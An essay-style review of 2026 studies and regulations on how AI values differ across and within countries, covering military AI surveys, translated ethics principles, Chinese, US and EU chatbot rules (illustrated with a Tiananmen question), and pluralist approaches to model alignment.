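*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey on human control of military AI, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries (China, Taiwan, the United States and six in Europe). Respondents rated six uses, from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People prefer to keep a human in charge of killing, but in most of these countries the public does not treat this as an absolute rule.

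Contrary to their expectations, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful also fear that rivals will use it, so they want their own military to have it. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for an agreement.

### Differences inside countries

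National averages can make countries look more united than they are. Jungherr and colleagues calculated that differences between the averages of nine countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance in support for military AI. Differences among people in the same country accounted for the other 95 percent. The gap between countries shrank by almost half once the researchers allowed for individual attitudes, such as how useful people think AI is and how ready they are to use force. Countries differ partly because some have more people who are optimistic about AI or more who are ready to use force, though every country has people of both kinds.

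A much larger survey found something similar about AI in general. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey results covering 40,960 people in 24 places, including the United States but not China. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About one person in nine had not heard of AI. Of those who chose an answer, 57 percent thought it was good.

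Flanders and Nungsari then sorted people into eleven groups by their other values, such as religion, trust in institutions and personal freedom, without using their opinion of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49 percent in the least favourable group to 62 percent in the most favourable, so groups with very different outlooks were divided to a similar degree. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of opinion on AI. The same value could also matter differently from group to group. Less religious people were more favourable to AI in one group but seemed less favourable in another.

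This evidence weakens the idea that each civilisation has its own view of AI, but the evidence has limits. Respondents in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster, and questions about whether AI is good for humanity are vague enough to hide disagreements. Earlier rounds of the World Values Survey found very large gaps between national averages on subjects such as homosexuality and the importance of God, and people ask chatbots about both.

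### What the same words mean

A multiple-choice survey also can't show whether people understand a word the same way. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico, Jamaica, New Zealand and France, and asked each one to define five common principles of AI ethics in terms of their own culture.

| Principle | Usual meaning in AI ethics | Meaning in the interviews |
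|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | A person controls their own data | A family or community decides together what to share |
| **Transparency** | The developer discloses how a system works | People can question a decision and trust whoever made it |
| **Fairness** | A system treats groups equally | People can get access to the system, and it represents them |

Some of these differences would change what a developer has to do. Under the usual definition of privacy, one person's consent is enough to use their data. One expert explained that in Māori culture people speak of "us, rather than I", so a person's consent might not cover information about their relatives. The researchers also heard about farmers who became reluctant to share data with a rain-prediction system because nobody could explain how it worked, and publishing its code would not have helped them.

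Oguine and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in who has the power to interpret shared values than in a lack of them. A few companies, governments and institutions decide what counts as fair or harmful, and everyone else has to live with their decisions. The experts gave the example of social media companies that apply their own rules on nudity in countries with different laws and customs. The researchers think that asking local people for advice or data does not correct this if those people cannot reject the outcome. They want communities to control their own data and help write the rules.

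The study is good evidence that these other meanings exist, but it does not show how common they are. It does not claim that 14 people speak for their cultures, and asking people for a definition based on their culture encourages them to give one that differs from the standard. The conclusion about power is still persuasive because it does not depend on how many people share each definition. But giving a community authority raises the problem that critics of the American anthropologists noticed in 1947. If a family decides together what is private, for example, it may overrule a daughter who wants to hide a message from her parents.

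### One question and three sets of rules

Governments have begun to write values into binding rules. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) contrasts the European Union's protection of fundamental rights with a market-led American approach and a state-led Chinese one. Wa Nkongolo calls the Chinese approach "controlled care", in which the state protects consumers from harmful algorithms but also keeps ideological control.

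Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened to the protesters in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. An accurate answer is that Chinese troops killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people in Beijing, mostly in the streets around the square.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state or that harms the country's image. A 2024 Chinese technical standard tests models on two samples of questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample, which contains questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes acceptable questions about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

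President Trump's July 2025 order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to put historical accuracy first and to be politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, a description that many Americans would consider partisan.

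The European Union does not require chatbots to repeat an official opinion. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people's freedom to receive information without interference from public authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Some member states ban particular statements, such as Holocaust denial.

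| | Whom the rules bind | The question about Tiananmen |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Services open to the public in mainland China | The chatbot must refuse or avoid an accurate answer |
| **United States** | Developers selling language models to federal agencies | The chatbot should answer accurately and admit uncertainty about the number of deaths |
| **European Union** | Developers and users of AI in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | The chatbot may answer accurately, and systematic censorship could count as a risk to fundamental rights |

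No model that gives everyone the same answer could satisfy all three. If it describes the killings, it breaks the Chinese rules. If it refuses, it fails the American test of accuracy, and in Europe its developer may have to justify the effect on freedom of information. The American and European rules are compatible in this case, but they could conflict over a protest against racism. A developer might adjust a model to reduce racial discrimination in Europe, and an American official might call that adjustment ideological.

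Companies can avoid the conflict by offering different versions of a model. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the original avoided, including ones about Tiananmen. Separate versions let all three governments enforce their rules at home, but they don't help a Chinese citizen who wants accurate answers. A developing country that adopts a Chinese model may also import Chinese censorship with it.

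The Chinese rules are evidence of what the government wants people to hear, which is not necessarily what they want to know. Because public opinion is so divided within each country, the large differences between these laws probably have more to do with who holds power than with national character.

### What to do about the disagreement

Supporters of a short list of red lines, such as those who signed the 2025 call at the UN, can leave the Tiananmen question to each country. Governments would ban only a few things, such as models that copy themselves without permission. Critics can reply that an AI system could comply with every ban and still help the police hunt dissidents. Even for machines that kill by themselves, a familiar red line, the nine-country survey did not find firm public opposition in most countries. Defenders of the short list can answer that it is meant to prevent disasters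 that cross borders, and that a longer list would attract fewer signatures. That is a good answer about loss of control, which threatens every government, but it leaves dissidents unprotected.

Gabriel, like Prabhakaran and colleagues, favours human rights as a common base for AI's values, partly because people in many cultures already use them to make claims. But governments endorse the same rights and then apply them differently. China helped to draft the Universal Declaration, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information, yet its government now restricts that freedom. *Lost in Translation* adds that privacy law usually protects individuals and ignores groups. Supporters can reply that countries may add group protections to a minimum set of individual rights, and that a government's dislike of a right does not refute it, since rights exist to restrain governments. This is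 a convincing moral argument, but it offers no way to make China or the United States accept limits they reject.

Pluralists would stop looking for one set of values for every model. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) outlines the main versions of this approach. A model could present several reasonable answers, let users steer it towards their own outlook, or give answers in proportion to how many people in a population hold each view. Different communities could also train their own models. The chatbot studies support pluralism, because no single model pleased most people even within the United States. Pluralism need not extend to safety. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", under which users could adjust a model as long as it followed certain common rules.

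If each government chooses one version for its whole population, the world will have many kinds of model, but most people will still have only one. The surveys of opinion within countries are a strong argument for letting users choose, but a government that censors chatbots is unlikely to agree.

Mushkani raises a different objection, which applies even where users are free to choose. Developers may collect many opinions and still decide by themselves how to categorize them. In one example, residents and community groups helped to train a model that draws public spaces. They came up with 634 ideas about what makes a place good, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The researchers then used majority votes to turn people's comparisons of images into simple preferences for training. People preferred the new model's pictures to the old model's more often than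 not. But many comparisons had ended in a neutral verdict, which might have meant that a design was good for one person and bad for another, and a majority vote loses that information.

Developers can fairly reply that no computer can learn from 634 ideas without simplifying them, and Mushkani accepts this. He asks developers to record disagreements, explain their categories, and let the people affected challenge and revise those categories after release. This standard is reasonable for a city planning its streets, but it would be far harder to apply to a chatbot with a billion users, because they would first have to agree on who may speak for them.

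Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News. He also insisted that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force stay under human oversight. The evidence on truthfulness and privacy is a serious objection to the claim that the principles are already known, because people may know the name of a principle and still disagree about what it requires. An institution created too early might enforce its founders' interpretation.

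The Pope's defenders could answer that settling such disputes is a main purpose of institutions. European countries set up a court of human rights before they agreed on the limits of free speech, and its judges have worked out many of those limits case by case. But those countries had first accepted the court's authority, whereas the United States and China have accepted no such authority over AI.
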